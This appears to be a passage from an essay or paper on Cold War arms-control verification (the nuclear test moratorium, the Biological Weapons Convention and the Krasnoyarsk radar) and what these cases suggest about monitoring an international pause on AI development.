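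Kennedy also complained that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on standby in case another country broke its word. A closed government may therefore be better both at hiding and at staying ready to cheat. The same could be true of an AI pause if one government could order its researchers to stay with a dormant project while the other's researchers left for new jobs. The second government would then be slow to restart its project, and slow restarts of this kind shortened the agreement considerably in Gan's model.

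### How much inspection would have been enough

In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain size, or about 20 a year, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test, a single test would have had about a 20% chance of being detected under the American proposal and about a 3% chance under the Soviet one.

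| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

Deterrence in the running example requires a detection rate of 11 per cent, so three inspections would not have deterred a country that needed only one test with comparable stakes. They would have been a more serious obstacle to a country that needed a series of tests. Bundy made the related point that different amounts of secret testing carried different risks.

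The assumption that inspectors would recognise a test was doubtful. In December 1959 American scientists in Geneva described the chance of a successful on-site inspection as "very small". But Air Force analysts had made the problem look worse than it was by greatly overestimating the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, each of which might hide a test. According to Burr and Montford, the analysts' work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the mistake.

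American officials also disagreed about how strict monitoring should be. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, reported in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence", the standard that would follow from the theory. Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone called this a new concept, and conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad system. Khrushchev gave one reason for resisting inspections in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

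In 1963 the governments finally agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but permitted them underground, where compliance could not be checked. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had advised Kennedy that such a ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. All three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing became routine as a result, and the American and Soviet arsenals continued to improve.

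### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, dated 25 November 1969, records President Nixon's decision, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by the time the convention came into force in 1975. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the decision partly to public criticism during the Vietnam War and partly to the biologist Matthew Meselson, who gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing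 that biological weapons were risky and of limited use to the United States. There was also diplomatic pressure. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter in which the American representative at the UN warned that his delegation would be in difficulty if the policy remained unsettled.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government voiced its suspicions the following year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s.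 When he and his colleagues were able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in the 1990s, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Conclusive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, some 17 years after the signing. The American and British governments pressed Gorbachev in private, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits lapsed within a few years and never included the main Russian military laboratories.

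American restraint can hardly have depended on monitoring, because it began when the Soviet Union had not made any promise that could be monitored. The stronger evidence is what the United States did later. If its restraint had been conditional on Soviet restraint, the outbreak in Sverdlovsk should have made it reconsider, and Pasechnik's account should have led it to resume production, but it did not resume production after either. This is consistent with a country whose static best reply was to go without biological weapons, once the payoffs include political drawbacks. With a large nuclear arsenal, the United States had little need for biological weapons and some reason to avoid advertising a cheap weapon to poorer states.

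Soviet leaders evidently judged their own interests differently, and they may also have misjudged the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who later defected, said he had believed that the United States was hiding a similar one until he visited American sites in 1991. If his colleagues thought the same, the United States had shown restraint for two decades without being believed, even though it was the more open side.

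The case fits the earlier proof that a hidden rival chooses whatever action has the highest payoff in the current round. It also shows that a government that gives up a weapon because it sees no use for it, as the United States did, cannot credibly threaten to take it up again and so has to punish cheating some other way.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, severely limited defences against long-range missiles. Both countries needed large radars to warn of an attack, but the same radars could help guide interceptors across a whole country. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

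In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, construction had been going on for several years, and analysts expected the radar to begin working in 1987. It stood almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

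The dispute over the Siberian radar was about its purpose, not its existence. Soviet officials said that it would track objects in space. An American government report of 1985, quoted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, cited other Soviet activities suggesting preparations for a nationwide missile defence. In private, Soviet officials knew that their case was weak. Vitaly Katayev conceded in a December 1986 note, since published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the ABM treaty because its antenna faced into Soviet territory.

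Moscow tried several ways to get out of the dispute over its Krasnoyarsk radar. It accused the United States of breaking the ABM Treaty with a new radar in Greenland, according to the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. In 1987 it let a group of Americans tour the Krasnoyarsk site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that this might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Moscow later offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, while still denying any violation.

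The United States stayed in the treaty and demanded for more than five years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. In the autumn of 1988, the Pentagon was still leading a study of how to respond. Like the students in Konstanz, the two governments had agreed on what each should do but not on what would follow a bad signal.

The pressure that worked came from another negotiation. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, explains that Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons and the radar was blocking it. In September 1989 he promised to remove it without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that it was an early-warning radar, put there for convenience and to save money. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that it was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Dismantling began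 in May 1990, almost seven years after the discovery (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

The breach was real, but if Shevardnadze was telling the truth, the most alarming American interpretation of it was wrong. The treaty's rule about location made that mistake less dangerous because the United States could object to something a satellite could photograph, without first proving what Soviet generals intended. The photographs also came early enough to allow a response, because a nationwide defence would have needed large numbers of interceptors as well as the radar, and those would have taken more years to build.

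### The cases beside the theory

| | Test moratorium | Biological Weapons Convention | ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was restraint a static best reply? | Probably for neither side | For the United States, but apparently not for Soviet leaders | Nearly, while missile defences worked badly |
| Who saw the evidence? | Both sides saw large tests, but preparations stayed hidden | Mainly Western intelligence services | Both sides |
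| When did it arrive? | At once for large tests | Conclusively after 17 years | About four years before the radar was due to work |
| What did the other side do? | It resumed testing | It protested but did not rearm | It protested and made removal a condition of a new treaty |

The entries in the first row are the least certain. For the ABM Treaty, the best evidence of this is that the United States closed its only permitted missile-defence site in 1976, soon after completing it. A country that gives up so little by complying needs little enforcement, so the treaty's survival is weaker evidence that satellite monitoring worked than it first appears.

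The three cases also differ in many ways not shown in the table, including the leaders, the weapons and relations between the two countries. They can illustrate the theory's conditions without showing how much each condition matters.

### Why AI may be different

An eight-month delay was tolerable in 1961 because each country already had enough nuclear weapons to do the other terrible damage. The United States did not depend on the moratorium for its safety, and the White House (1961) responded to the Soviet announcement on 31 August by expressing confidence in the American stockpile. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the side that had paused might have no comparable protection while it caught up.

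The biological case is even less reassuring, because the United States gave up weapons it thought it could do without. Few governments think that about advanced AI, which could bring commercial and scientific benefits as well as military ones. Only a strong fear of losing control of the technology could make restraint equally attractive.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists further differences between nuclear weapons and AI, drawing on an article by Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons require large physical facilities, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. AI also changes so quickly that the systems under negotiation may already be out of date.

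The contrast in physical size is weaker for frontier training, which needs large data centres. But the Krasnoyarsk radar's position and orientation were enough to show that it broke the treaty, whereas an observer cannot tell from the outside of a data centre whether it is breaking an agreement.

Inspectors enforcing a later treaty on medium-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could check this physical test. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test for harmful capabilities, because methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on computing power would avoid part of this problem.

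The historical record is also a biased sample. Historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered, and a well-hidden breach looks like compliance. Suppose countries secretly break 40 agreements out of 100, and 30 per cent of these breaches are discovered. The record will then show 12 violations and 88 agreements apparently kept, of which 28 were broken.

Delays in discovery look shorter than they are for the same reason. If a secret breach has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, discovery takes 20 years on average. But ten years after the breaches began, only 40 per cent of them will have been discovered, after an average of about five years. A historian writing in 1988 would have known about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which a satellite had found within a few years, but could have described the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty with one suspicious outbreak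 and no proven Soviet programme.
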